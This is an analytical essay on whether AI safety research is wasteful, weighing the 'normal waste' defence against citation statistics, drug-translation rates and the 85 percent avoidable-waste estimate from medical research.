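# Wasted research in AI safety and in other fields

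## What does the argument say, and what counts as wasted research?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. Technical researchers test how language models behave, look for ways to supervise them, and study the computations inside them (interpretability). Others work on policy and governance.

Some critics expect most AI safety research to turn out useless. Defenders often reply that researchers in every field discard much of what they produce, so waste in AI safety gives no reason to spend less on it. This reply, the argument from normal waste, is partly common sense, but it combines claims that need different kinds of evidence, and the meaning of "waste" tends to change from one claim to the next.

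### The field and its money

People do this work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in nonprofits, in universities and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, gives a fairly complete headcount of about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, about 600 of them in technical work. The same author had counted 400 in 2022. The numbers are rough because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published output. One reader noticed that every revision had also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might be 50 to 100 percent too low. Even if the count were doubled, the field would be small. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) uses a rough estimate of staffing at the AI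 companies to suggest that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Outside the companies, much of the money comes from philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The funding platform Manifund lists thirteen funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and their 2026 forecasts add up to about $1.85 billion. That sum is too high, since some funders pass money to others on the list, and many of the entries are best guesses, but the amount that could be wasted is still more than a billion dollars a year.

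### The objection

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected about three dozen objections to worrying about AI and sorted them into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety itself, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous objections. Three of them amount to claiming that safety research is wasted effort.

One objection is that the danger is too distant. If superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more capable than people in all areas, are centuries away, then money spent on them now is wasted. Yampolskiy answers that the safety mechanisms might take even longer to develop than the machines, and that the machines might come early. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, discusses a well-known comparison between worrying about AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It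 repeats the reply that people are already putting resources into more capable AI, so a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there. The strength of the objection depends almost entirely on forecasts, and the field's largest funder now works on the view that transformative AI may arrive soon.

Another objection is that the work cannot be done yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman made this objection in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He said that proposing specific safeguards against artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Littman objected to designing mechanisms for a machine nobody understood, but not to raising awareness or scoping out possibilities.

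Yampolskiy's 2021 answer to this is weak. He points to the many publications by safety researchers, including his own, but the number of papers doesn't show whether they will be useful, which is the point in dispute. The 2023 survey makes a better argument. AI systems already exist and act in the world, so safety work can proceed alongside them without waiting for a finished invention. This argument has become stronger since Littman spoke, because large language models and interpretability are now two of the three largest categories in the LessWrong headcount, and the people working on them have real systems to experiment on. It still leaves room for a new version of Littman's objection, that methods built for present systems will not fit later ones.

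The remaining objection is that the problem has no solution. Yampolskiy cites published arguments that parts of it, such as reliably containing an AI system or verifying its behaviour, are impossible, and some people conclude that research on control is futile. He replies that solvability is an open question and that "not trying is the first step towards failure", though the same could be said in defence of research on perpetual motion. A stronger reply is that a convincing proof that nobody can control a very capable system would be among the most useful results the field could produce, because it would be a reason not to build one. Yampolskiy also raises a concern about impossibility research, which is that a theoretical limit may not matter in practice but still deter funders and newcomers.

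His miscellany also contains a less familiar argument that safety research is wasted. Some scholars think ordinary AI research will solve the safety problem as a by-product. If so, safety researchers may be wasting effort on sound work that others would have done anyway.

Both surveys side against the sceptics. Yampolskiy likens denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, and the 2023 survey sorts sceptical views by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, so neither is a good source for the strongest objections. The 2023 survey does include an early and unusually frank defence of the research. In a 2018 article, *Is AI Safety Research a Waste of Time?*, the writer Dan Faggella granted that AGI might turn out so different from what people imagine that "all this thinking will be for naught". He still thought that "at least some of it" was "worth a shot".

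Faggella's reply often appears alongside the argument from normal waste, but it differs in making no comparison with medicine or physics. He says a gamble can be worth taking even if the whole stake may be lost, and his last few words limit the size of the stake.

### The argument in premises

The argument from normal waste needs more machinery. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Every productive field of research discards much of its work.
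2. AI safety research discards no more than those fields do, or no more than its stakes justify.
3. Discarded work costs only its inputs, that is, the money and labour that went into it.
4. So waste is no reason to invest less in AI safety research.

One can test the claim about productive fields by measuring the share of papers that nobody cites within ten years, the share of drug candidates that never reach patients, or the share of research directions (lines of work spanning several projects with a common method or aim) that their main researchers abandon. These figures have to come from fields that also produced useful results, because a high discard rate in a field that produced none would not be reassuring.

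The claim about AI safety has two halves joined by an "or", which makes it easy to retreat from one to the other. Testing whether AI safety discards no more research than other fields do would require applying the same measure over the same period, preferably to fields of similar age. Age matters because the LessWrong headcount shows slow growth until about 2020 and fast growth afterwards, so much of the field's output is only a few years old and later researchers have had little time to use it or forget it. The comparison is also difficult because plenty of AI safety work appears as forum posts and company reports, which an index of journals will miss. A critic complains in *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* that the AGI safety community has not tried to bring its work into academia or mainstream science, but that is wrong as a blanket statement, since Yampolskiy could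 already list safety centres at MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge in 2021.

Whether the stakes in AI safety justify the share of research it discards is a separate question, which counting papers cannot settle. It requires estimates of how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much the research lowers that likelihood. Anyone who puts the harm high enough can excuse any discard rate. Yampolskiy, answering people who think superintelligence is almost impossible, suggests that multiplying even the tiniest probability by "the infinite value of the Universe" gives a result that goes against them. But if the value at stake is infinite, every project with some chance of helping has the same infinite expected value, however careless it is, and a funder cannot use expected value to choose between them. The appeal to stakes is useful only with finite numbers that somebody is prepared to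 defend.

Evidence of side effects would refute the premise that discarded work wastes only the resources put into it. For example, safety results might have helped make AI systems more dangerous or given people false confidence in them. The premise would also understate the waste if bad research directions are hard to close. In a comment on *When is AI safety research harmful*, a reader argued that research programmes are often harder to stop than to start, contrary to an argument some people make for continuing safety research of uncertain value. The reader's reason was that work can be very hard to stop once people draw a salary for it, particularly when only insiders can judge its worth. If so, a bad research direction uses up more resources every year until somebody manages to close it. Data on how long such directions continue after results count against them would help test this claim.

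A project's budget may understate the resources it uses. Technical staff numbers are growing by about 21 percent a year, according to the LessWrong post, while Coefficient Giving's commitments are on course to nearly triple between 2025 and 2026. If people are scarcer than money, the main loss from a failed project is the work its researchers would otherwise have done.

The conclusion removes one reason for cutting investment in AI safety research, but it doesn't show that investment should increase. Someone could accept all three premises and still want to spend less now, for example because they think the next million dollars would do more good in another field, or in AI safety ten years from now.

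### Five things people call waste

Suppose a team believes it can catch a language model lying by reading a certain signal inside the model. The idea is plausible but untested. The team spends a year testing it carefully, finds that the signal does not track lying, and publishes the result, but nobody ever cites the paper. Whether this research was wasted depends on which of five meanings of "wasted" a critic has in mind.

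| Sense of waste | Work falls under it if | The uncited experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unused work | nobody has built on it or applied it within a stated period | Yes by citation count, though perhaps not in fact |
| False finding | its conclusion is wrong | No |
| Avoidable waste | it lost value through faults that people could have prevented at the time | No, provided the team checked earlier work and reported properly |
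| Unavoidable failure | it was a reasonable attempt that did not work out, and nobody could have known so beforehand | Yes if the goal was a working lie detector, no if the goal was to find out |
| Abandoned direction | the main workers on a line of research have stopped pursuing it | Not by itself, though it may be why they stopped |

The first row is hard to measure. A researcher who reads the paper and drops a plan to try the same method has used it well but will probably never cite it. Much of the benefit of negative results comes from helping people avoid work, which citation databases don't record. Any estimate of unused work that relies on citations will therefore overstate the waste in a field that rules out many ideas.

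False findings can be the most heavily used work of all, and in that case the damage comes from their use. Only some of them are avoidable waste, because careful people following good methods will sometimes get a wrong answer by bad luck. Avoidable waste also includes true results that go unpublished. In *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research* (2017), Paul Glasziou and Iain Chalmers, two researchers on medical evidence, discussed how failures to replicate relate to their own estimate of waste. As the title indicates, they thought that even an attempt to check a finding could add to the waste.

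The idea of avoidable waste comes from Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), whose paper *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence* opens with a medical researcher who had myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Four randomised trials relevant to his condition remained unpublished years after their preliminary findings had appeared in meeting abstracts, so he had to choose his treatment without them. The trials may have been excellent, but they were of little help to him because nobody had finished reporting them. This kind of loss is behind the claim in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?* (Glasziou and Chalmers, 2016) that 85 percent of health research is avoidably wasted.

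Later writers have divided such losses more finely. *Reducing ‘avoidable research waste’ in applied linguistics research*, a review that carries the idea over from medicine to the study of language, uses five categories:

- asking the wrong questions
- failing to set new research in the context of existing research
- inefficient regulation or management
- failing to disseminate findings
- poor reporting

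The lie-detector experiment could belong on this list even if the experiment itself were unchanged. If the team hadn't published its result, the waste would have come from a failure of dissemination. If another group had already ruled the method out in a paper the team never looked for, the team could have avoided the whole year of work.

Of the five, only unavoidable failure gives much support to the argument from normal waste. If a field cannot find the methods that work without trying some that do not, then some failure is necessary for success, and it makes sense to expect it in AI safety too. But Chalmers and Glasziou documented avoidable waste because they wanted less of it, and a high rate in medicine does not excuse a high rate in AI safety. Citing the 85 percent figure as proof that waste is normal is therefore a weak defense. Critics are also mistaken when they count an abandoned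 direction as wasted money. People often abandon a direction because they learned something, and the lie-detector team would have been wasteful to carry on.

### Judging a project beforehand and afterwards

Several of these disagreements come from differing views on whether to judge a project by what people knew when it began or by how it ended.

A project that costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth $30 million has an expected value of $3 million, three times its cost. A funder who knows this should pay for it. If the funder pays for many such projects, about nine in ten will come to nothing, and an auditor who looks only at the outcomes will report a failure rate of 90 percent. The auditor is right about the rate but wrong to conclude that the funder chose badly. Backers make the same mistake when a careless project succeeds by luck and they take the success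 as proof of their judgement.

Unused work, false findings and abandoned directions can all be identified from how a project ended. To distinguish avoidable waste from unavoidable failure, one has to reconstruct what people knew at the start, or could have known. What they could have known matters because a team that repeats a failed study because it never searched the literature acted reasonably on what it knew, but the waste was still avoidable.

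Defenders of AI safety research tend to judge whether it is worthwhile before its results are known. Faggella's "worth a shot" is one such judgement. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make another when they remark that even if the safety problem turned out to be easy and every safety researcher lost their job, humanity would still be better off than if nobody had considered it. They also compare waiting for the danger to appear with buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. The comparison is fair in one respect, since few people think an extinguisher was wasted because there was no fire. But a buyer has good reason to believe that an extinguisher puts out fires, whereas much safety research is funded to find out whether anything would work against the danger.

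Judging a project by its odds beforehand can excuse any failure, because any failure could have been a good bet. Funders can guard against this by writing the odds down in advance and checking them against the results of many projects. If a funder gives each of ten projects a one-in-ten chance and all ten fail, that proves little, since the probability of ten failures at those odds is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If fifty out of fifty fail, the probability is only about half a percent, and the funder was very probably too hopeful.

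That check assumes the projects fail independently, as drug candidates for unrelated diseases more or less do. The objections to AI safety research mostly describe failures with a common cause. If the problem is unsolvable, or if later systems differ too much from present ones, a great many projects fail together. In the extreme case, where all fifty succeed or fail as one, the probability of fifty failures at one-in-ten odds of success is 90 percent, equal to that of a single failure. The funder's record would then look the same whether the estimated odds were accurate or far too high.

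## How much published research is never used?

The argument from normal waste assumes that every productive field discards much of its work. A popular version of this assumption, that most academic papers are never cited, is wrong for the sciences as a whole and was already wrong when it became popular. The assumption holds up much better if "use" means reaching patients, since only about one in twenty promising biomedical findings gets that far, even after two decades.

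### The 55 percent figure

Alarm over uncited papers began when *Publishing by – and for? – the Numbers* (Hamilton, 1990), a news story in the journal *Science*, reported that 55 percent of papers from 1981 to 1985 had received no citations within five years. The count came from David Pendlebury, an analyst at the Institute for Scientific Information, whose index was then the standard record of citations. Hamilton asked whether more than half of the scientific literature was "essentially worthless" and collected reactions from nearly twenty academics and officials. Most found the number worrying, and several blamed researchers who publish to win grants and promotions. But Maxine Singer, president of the Carnegie Institution, said the number was hard to evaluate without knowing what it included.

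*Research Papers* (Hamilton, 1991) put the uncited share of items from 1984 at 47.4 percent in the sciences and 74.7 percent in the social sciences. *Science, Citation, and Funding* (Pendlebury, 1991), a later letter to the same journal, explained that these counts covered everything the indexed journals printed, including meeting abstracts, editorials, letters and obituaries as well as articles. Items other than articles made up about 27 percent of the science index and 69 percent of the arts and humanities index. For articles alone, the uncited share after four years was 22.4 percent in the sciences, 48.0 percent in the social sciences and 93.1 percent in the arts and humanities. For science articles by American authors, it was 14.7 percent.

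Few people noticed the correction. Harzing (2025), in *Myth busted*, counted 200 citations to Hamilton's first story in the Web of Science, a large citation database, and 72 to Pendlebury's letter. Only four of the ten most recent accessible papers that cited the letter represented it correctly. Harzing also retells how an even gloomier claim, that 90 percent of papers are never cited, came from the opening paragraph of a 2007 magazine article. When Dahlia Remler, a professor in New York, looked into it, the article's author replied that the magazine's editor had written that paragraph, probably using figures from a lecture he had attended.

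### Why the uncited share fell

Later counts are much lower. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) covered more than 27 million papers and excluded citations by a paper's own first author. Among papers from 2002, 12 percent in medicine, 27 percent in the natural sciences and engineering, and 32 percent in the social sciences were still uncited after five years. At the start of the twentieth century, only 10 to 20 percent of papers were cited at all in their first few years. Richard Van Noorden's 2017 review in *Nature* plotted the continuing decline in the uncited share between 1980 and 2005. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) excluded self-citations and found that the share of papers uncited after ten years fell from 34 percent for papers from 1980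 to 11 percent for papers from 2010.

Larivière and colleagues took the trend as a sign that scientists were using published work more efficiently. But longer reference lists could also explain it. *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008), by Wallace and two of the same authors, Larivière and Gingras, found that a paper's chance of staying uncited depends mainly on the ratio of references to published papers. If reference lists double in length while the number of papers stays the same, more papers will be cited whether or not anyone finds them more useful. Digital search probably also contributed by making papers easier to find.

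The same mechanism explains much of the difference between fields. *Uncited papers are not unread* (Golosovsky, 2020) followed articles from 1984, the year of Pendlebury's corrected figures, for up to 28 years. By then 7.1 percent of the physics papers, 14 percent of the economics papers and 26 percent of the mathematics papers were still uncited, and all three figures were still falling. The physics papers came from 82 leading journals, so fewer of them would have gone uncited than in Pendlebury's sample over any period, but the extra two decades clearly lowered the share too.

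Golosovsky's model treats citations as random arrivals. Each paper has a certain appeal to later authors, and this appeal, the paper's age and the supply of new references together set the rate at which citations arrive. A paper with an expected number of citations Λ stays uncited with probability e^(−Λ). Even a paper that could expect two citations therefore has a chance of about 13.5 percent of getting none. Averaged over papers of differing appeal, the uncited share comes out at roughly

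1 / (1 + M)

where M is the average number of direct citations per paper, meaning those from authors who found the paper themselves and did not copy it from someone else's reference list. If M is 4, a fifth of papers stay uncited. The spread of appeal was almost identical in the three fields. M was different, because the reference lists were. Counting only references to papers in the database, the average list had 18 entries in physics, 8 in economics and 3.6 in mathematics, where authors more often cite books. So the high figure for mathematics is no evidence that mathematicians produce more useless papers.

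In Golosovsky's model, chance and modest appeal produce about the right number of uncited papers, so there is no need to assume a separate class of papers that would never be cited. Golosovsky concludes that uncited papers are "not unread", but the model can't show this because it contains no data on reading. It also can't distinguish a good paper that was unlucky from one that nobody wanted.

### Field, document type and window

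*Zero Impact* (Nicolaisen and Frandsen, 2019), the broadest recent study, covered 29.5 million documents from 1996 to 2015 in the Scopus database. About a quarter had no citations by December 2018. For journal articles, the uncited share ranged from 11 percent in physics and astronomy to 33 percent in the arts and humanities. The uncited share varied at least as much by document type. In computer science, 16 percent of articles but 33 percent of conference papers had no citations, and conference papers made up nearly 60 percent of the field's output. In physics, where conferences matter less, 51 percent of conference papers had none.

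Even within computer science, estimates of the share of papers that go uncited can differ thirtyfold depending on the sample. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) reports that 32 papers, or 1.5 percent of its sample from systems conferences, were uncited after five years. It quotes an earlier estimate of 44.8 percent for the whole discipline over the same period. The selection of conferences probably accounts for much of the gap, since systems papers may well be more useful than other computer science papers but are unlikely to be thirty times more useful.

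*Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) counts Google Scholar citations, as of May 2026, for papers from a Brazilian AI conference. Of the 147 papers from 2025, 128 (87 percent) had none, as did 41 of the 116 papers (35 percent) from 2024. Among papers at least three years old, the share settled at around 12 percent, so counting only the latest year would greatly overstate how many papers are never cited. The mean is also a poor guide to how often a typical paper is cited. The 2020 papers had a median of 4 citations but a mean of 17.9, because a single paper on the language model BERTimbau had 1,008.

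Hamilton's 1991 story put the uncited share of business research at 76.6 percent. Harzing repeated the count for management articles from 2020, leaving out editorials, book reviews and similar items, and found that 134 of just over 4,000 (3.3 percent) were uncited in September 2025. The humanities remain the exception, at least in databases of articles. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) reports that only 40 percent of humanities papers from 2011 had been cited, compared with over 81 percent in the physical and life sciences. Humanities scholars publish much of their work in books, and cite books, so a count of journal articles misses many of their citations.

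### What a citation proves

A single citation is enough for a paper to count as "used", even if it is only a passing mention. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) applies a stricter test in computer science, counting a citation as influential only if the citing paper uses or extends the earlier work. Between about 3.5 and 6 percent of citations met this test, depending on the publisher. The dataset contains 17.1 million citations to 850,000 papers, or about 20 each, so the average paper had roughly one influential citation. Because a few papers receive a large share of all citations, many others must have had no influential citations, including some that were cited a fair number of times.

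Citations are not a reliable sign of useful knowledge, as Hamilton's own story shows. It is one of the most cited items he wrote for *Science*, and many of the people citing it were repeating a misreading.

Counting citations can also miss real use. More than 11,000 articles mention Publish or Perish, a program Harzing wrote for analysing citations, but only about 2,000 list it among their references. Laboratory workers follow published protocols without citing them. Van Noorden's review described an uncited paper on the discovery of nodding club-moss, a record that went into plant atlases and databases. Negative results like that of the hypothetical lie-detector test also belong on Harzing's list. Uncited work can therefore be useful, but nobody seems to know how often it is. Citation counts can overstate use as well as understate it, and there is no good reason to think the two errors cancel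 out.

### From a promising claim to a patient

A more demanding test is to pick out findings whose authors promised a practical benefit and see what became of them. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, did this with 101 articles from six leading basic-science journals, all from 1979 to 1983 and all claiming that the work could lead to a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002:

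- 27 of the technologies had gone into at least one published randomised trial
- 19 had a trial with a favourable result
- 5 had a licence for clinical use
- 1 was in extensive use for its licensed purpose

So 96 of the papers, or 95 percent, had not led to licensed treatments after roughly twenty years. Yet nearly all the papers would count as used in a citation study, because they were prominent and appeared in leading journals, and Pendlebury noted that articles in the highest-impact journals almost never go uncited. Other biologists may have learned a great deal from those 96.

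The unused findings may not have been weaker than the ones that were used. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports that, of 1,026 agents that researchers had tested in animals as stroke treatments, those that went on to human trials had shown about the same benefit in animals as those that did not. The size of the effect therefore didn't determine which agents moved forward. Company involvement seems to have mattered in the 101-article study, where findings with an industry author moved into human trials about eight times faster. Companies may pick better prospects, or they may simply have the money to run trials.

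A larger review found slightly better progress through the early steps. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) collected 367 therapies from 122 earlier reviews. Among the 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old, 50 percent had reached some human study, 40 percent a randomised trial and 5 percent regulatory approval. The approval rate was 20 percent for cancer, 1 percent for circulatory diseases and zero for mental disorders, though the cancer figure rests on only 15 therapies. The sample leans towards therapies that interested someone enough to review their progress, so the rates for everything tried in animals may be lower. For 49 of the therapies, the first animal study came out after the first human one.

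*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in rodents and rabbits and found that 20 percent led to human trials. It then classified 83 drugs from that group. Only 3 of them (3.6 percent) had been approved as the first of their kind for the injury in question. This figure is not directly comparable to the 5 percent in Ineichen and colleagues' review, because these drugs had already reached human trials. Another 29 had been approved for some other condition. That could count as use, but the group includes statins, which owe little of their place on the market to research on injured animals. How often drugs fail during trials, and why companies drop them, is a separate question from whether anyone takes up the original research.

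### Patents

Much more research appears to be used when use is measured by links to patents. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced chains of citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles in a 2017 paper in *Science*. About 80 percent of articles with at least one citation were linked to a later patent, typically through a chain of two to four citations.

Their method counts links to basic research generously. If a patent cites paper A, which cites paper B, which cites paper C, then all three are linked to the patent, even if paper B mentions paper C only in a sentence of its introduction. The 80 percent also excludes articles that have never been cited, which can't be linked to a patent. On the other hand, patents cite work mainly to establish what is legally new, and inventors often rely on science that their patents don't cite. The figure is best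 read as evidence that science and invention are closely connected, not that inventors used four papers in five.

Many patents also go unused. Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016), in *The fate of patented inventions*, surveyed American inventors about triadic patents, the relatively valuable kind that owners seek in the United States, Europe and Japan. Owners had commercialised 55 percent of them. Another 17 percent were unused at least partly because the owner wanted to block rivals, although blocking was the only purpose for just 3 percent. The remaining 28 percent had neither commercial use nor a blocking motive. Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016), in *Used, Blocking and Sleeping Patents*, surveyed inventors in Europe, the United States and Japan and found that owners neither used a substantial share of patents themselves nor sold or licensed them to others. Blocking patents are hard to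 count in any measure of waste, because they can be valuable to their owners while keeping everyone else from using the invention.

### How long to wait

Two American studies from the 1960s show how much the answer depends on the period studied. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced the origins of twenty weapons systems and identified about 700 research contributions. About 91 percent were technology and 9 percent were science, with undirected basic science accounting for only 0.3 percent. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, sponsored its own study, TRACES, which examined the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. It reported in 1968 that about 70 percent of the key events were research with no practical mission.

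Hindsight mostly looked back about twenty years, to the end of the Second World War. TRACES went back further, and much of the basic research it credited took place twenty to thirty years before the innovation, or earlier. A twenty-year window would have missed most of that research. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor, and they covered different subjects: Hindsight examined weapons, while TRACES examined innovations such as contraceptives.

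Medicine had a similar dispute, in this case over method and what counts as basic research. The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported in 1976 that 40 percent of the articles essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim at the time. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a critique of animal experiments, quotes a later re-examination that put the share of basic research between 2 and 21 percent and found the original method "not repeatable, reliable, or valid".

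None of these studies can be used to estimate what share of research goes unused, because they all start from a success and work backwards, which leaves out the projects that led nowhere. Even if basic research contributed to every major invention, 99 percent of basic research could still have had no effect on anything.

Studies that work forwards avoid that problem but can follow research for only a limited time. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such studies, describes a project that followed 51 applications for permission to experiment on animals and found very little use in the clinic. The project stopped after ten years, which the review considers rather short. Data from Ineichen and colleagues support that criticism, since even the therapies that won approval took a median of ten years to do so after the first animal study.

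Some papers attract attention only after many years. Specialists in citation data call them "sleeping beauties". In a 1970 master's thesis, for example, the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient way to calculate how each step in a long computation affects the final result. This is the core of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, but by 1980 AI researchers had made almost no use of it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in the field in 1986, and networks trained with it became the dominant approach to image recognition only after 2012.

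Such cases can be too reassuring, because nobody tells stories about the theses that are still neglected. The evidence on how often neglected work is eventually used is mixed. Nicolaisen and Frandsen cite a study of demography in which an uncited article's chance of getting a first citation did not decline with age. But in the model by Wallace, Larivière and Gingras, only a small share of references goes to old papers that nobody has cited before. In the study of 101 biomedical claims, a technology without a published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one. Since some findings are used only after a long wait, there is good reason to be cautious about calling a neglected finding useless, but little reason to expect that any particular one will turn out to matter.

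### The figures together

| Measure of non-use | Field and sample | Window | Share unused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation, all printed items | Indexed journals, 1981–85 | 5 years | 55% | Hamilton |
| No citation, articles only | Sciences, 1984 | 4 years | 22.4% | Pendlebury |
| No citation | Physics, 1984 | 25–28 years | 7.1% | Golosovsky |
| No citation | Mathematics, 1984 | 25–28 years | 26% | Golosovsky |
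| No citation, self-citations excluded | All fields, 2010 | 10 years | 11% | Kozlowski and colleagues |
| No citation | Management articles, 2020 | About 5 years | 3.3% | Harzing |
| No citation | AI, one Brazilian conference, 2025 | To May 2026 | 87% | *Eleven Years of BRACIS* |
| No randomised trial | Promising biomedical claims, 1979–83 | About 20 years | 73% | Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues |
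| No licensed use | Same claims | About 20 years | 95% | Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues |
| No regulatory approval | Therapies tested in animals | At least 10 years | 95% | Ineichen and colleagues |
| No chain of citations to a patent | Articles with at least one citation | Varies with the article's age | 20% | Ahmadpoor and Jones |
| No commercial use | Triadic patents | To the date of the survey | 45% | Walsh and colleagues |

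Averaging these rows would be meaningless, because they count different users. A biologist who builds on a colleague's experiment has used it, and so has a patient who takes the resulting drug, but the drug may take twenty years to reach patients or never reach them. Someone could argue that waste is normal by quoting the 95 percent, or that AI safety is unusually wasteful by comparing its newest papers with physics articles that have had 25 years to find readers.

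## How much research is lost to avoidable faults?

The best-known estimate of how much research is lost to avoidable faults is 85 percent, which Chalmers and Glasziou proposed for health research in 2009. The figure has held up well as a rough estimate of the share of clinical trials with at least one serious fault. It is much weaker as an estimate of the share of money lost, and nobody has shown that it applies outside medicine. Citation counts and drug approvals can't measure avoidable losses, because they only track what happened to research after it was finished.

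### Three halves

Chalmers and Glasziou described four stages at which a study can lose its value: the choice of question, the design, publication, and the quality of the report. They put the loss at roughly half for each of the last three stages and left the choice of question out of the sum. If the losses are independent, the share of studies that survives is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Of 100 studies, 50 are published, 25 of those have usable reports, and 12.5 of those are also free of serious design flaws. The other 87.5 have at least one of these faults, and Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou rounded this down to 85.

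The evidence for the design half is thin in places. The first concern is that researchers often plan trials without consulting a systematic review, which is a structured summary of the existing evidence. The 2009 article supports this with a survey in which only 11 of 24 responding authors had known of the relevant reviews when they designed their trials. The second concern is bias. In 234 trials from leading journals, the steps to hide which treatment the next patient would receive were inadequate in 18 percent and unclear in 26 percent. Some of the unclear trials may have been sound but poorly reported, and the calculation already counts poor reports at another stage. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) cites a larger review that found a high risk of bias in at least one design element in 556 of 1,286 trials,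 or 43 percent.

The reporting half combines two measures. About 40 percent of trial reports described the treatment too poorly for a clinician to use it, and researchers left more than half of their planned outcomes unreported. A trial that omits a minor outcome is still usable, so the second measure probably overstates the loss. A stricter test is whether a trial contributes to the pooled analyses that guide treatment. *Reasons for missing evidence in rehabilitation meta-analyses* quotes an earlier finding that 78 percent of the trials in one sample contributed nothing to the analyses of the most important outcomes.

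### The dispute over unpublished trials

Critics have concentrated on the claim that about half of clinical trials go unpublished. Adam Jacobs, a statistician who blogs as Stats Guy, attacked it in *Zombie statistics on half of all clinical trials unpublished* (2015). *The truth, the whole truth, or about half of the truth* (Marchington and Jacobs, 2017) lists his employer as Premier Research, which runs trials for drug makers, so he had an interest in the matter, but his objections are good. Many of the low publication rates came from trials of the 1980s and 1990s, and many studies looked only for journal articles, although researchers can now also post results on public registries. One study that counted both found results for 80 percent of 546 trials.

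Jacobs also discussed a study of 635 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which found that 68 percent had been published in a journal. Glasziou and Chalmers cite the same study in their 2016 defence as evidence that about half of trials are never published. The figures differ partly because of timing. According to *Recruitment and retention in obesity prevention and treatment trials*, more than half of those trials had no journal article 30 months after they ended, but only a third had none after 51 months.

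In *Can it really be true that 50% of research is unpublished?*, Glasziou and Chalmers (2017) replied with newer data. Of 4,347 registered trials, 57 percent had appeared in journals and 67 percent had results available in some form. They conceded that the true loss might be 30 or 40 percent but argued that this would still be serious.

Later evidence is mixed. Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* (2024) pooled 204 studies covering 165,135 trials and found that 53 percent of the trials had been published in a journal. It did not count results reported elsewhere, and some of its studies date from the early 1990s. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed about 1,100 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 and found that 84 percent had reported results, in a journal or elsewhere, after more than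 five years.

The dispute affects the headline estimate less than either side seems to think. If 30 percent of trials go unreported and the other two loss estimates of 50 percent are right, the total loss is 82.5 percent. With California's figure of 16 percent unreported, it is 79 percent, and even if all trials were reported, it would be 75 percent.

Missing trials also bias the published evidence, because they aren't a random sample. Cochrane found that the odds of publication were about 2.7 times as high for trials with positive results. Even a doctor who reads every published trial will therefore tend to think treatments work better than they do.

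### Do the faults overlap?

Multiplying the three halves assumes that a badly designed study is as likely as a good one to be published and clearly reported. Glasziou and Chalmers note in a footnote that the reporting figure comes only from published studies, so it needs no such assumption. They do assume that design flaws and publication are independent. Out of 100 studies, 25 would be published and well reported. If the faults overlapped as much as possible, all 25 would also have sound designs and the loss would be 75 percent, while with as little overlap as possible, none would and the loss would be 100 percent.

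Several teams have since avoided the assumption by checking the same trials for all three faults:

- *Characteristics and Research Waste Among Randomized Clinical Trials in Gastric Cancer* (2021) found at least one fault in 119 of 137 trials, or 86.9 percent.
- *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials of global bariatric surgery* (2023) found at least one in 143 of 171 trials of weight-loss surgery, or 83.6 percent.
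- *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials of global gastroesophageal reflux disease and hiatus hernia* (2025) found at least one in 156 of 180 trials, or 86.7 percent.

These results are very close to the original guess, but much of the agreement comes from non-publication. In the surgery study, 97 of the 171 trials were unpublished. Of the 74 published trials, 46 (62 percent) had a design or reporting fault. That share would be 75 percent if each kind of fault independently affected half of the trials.

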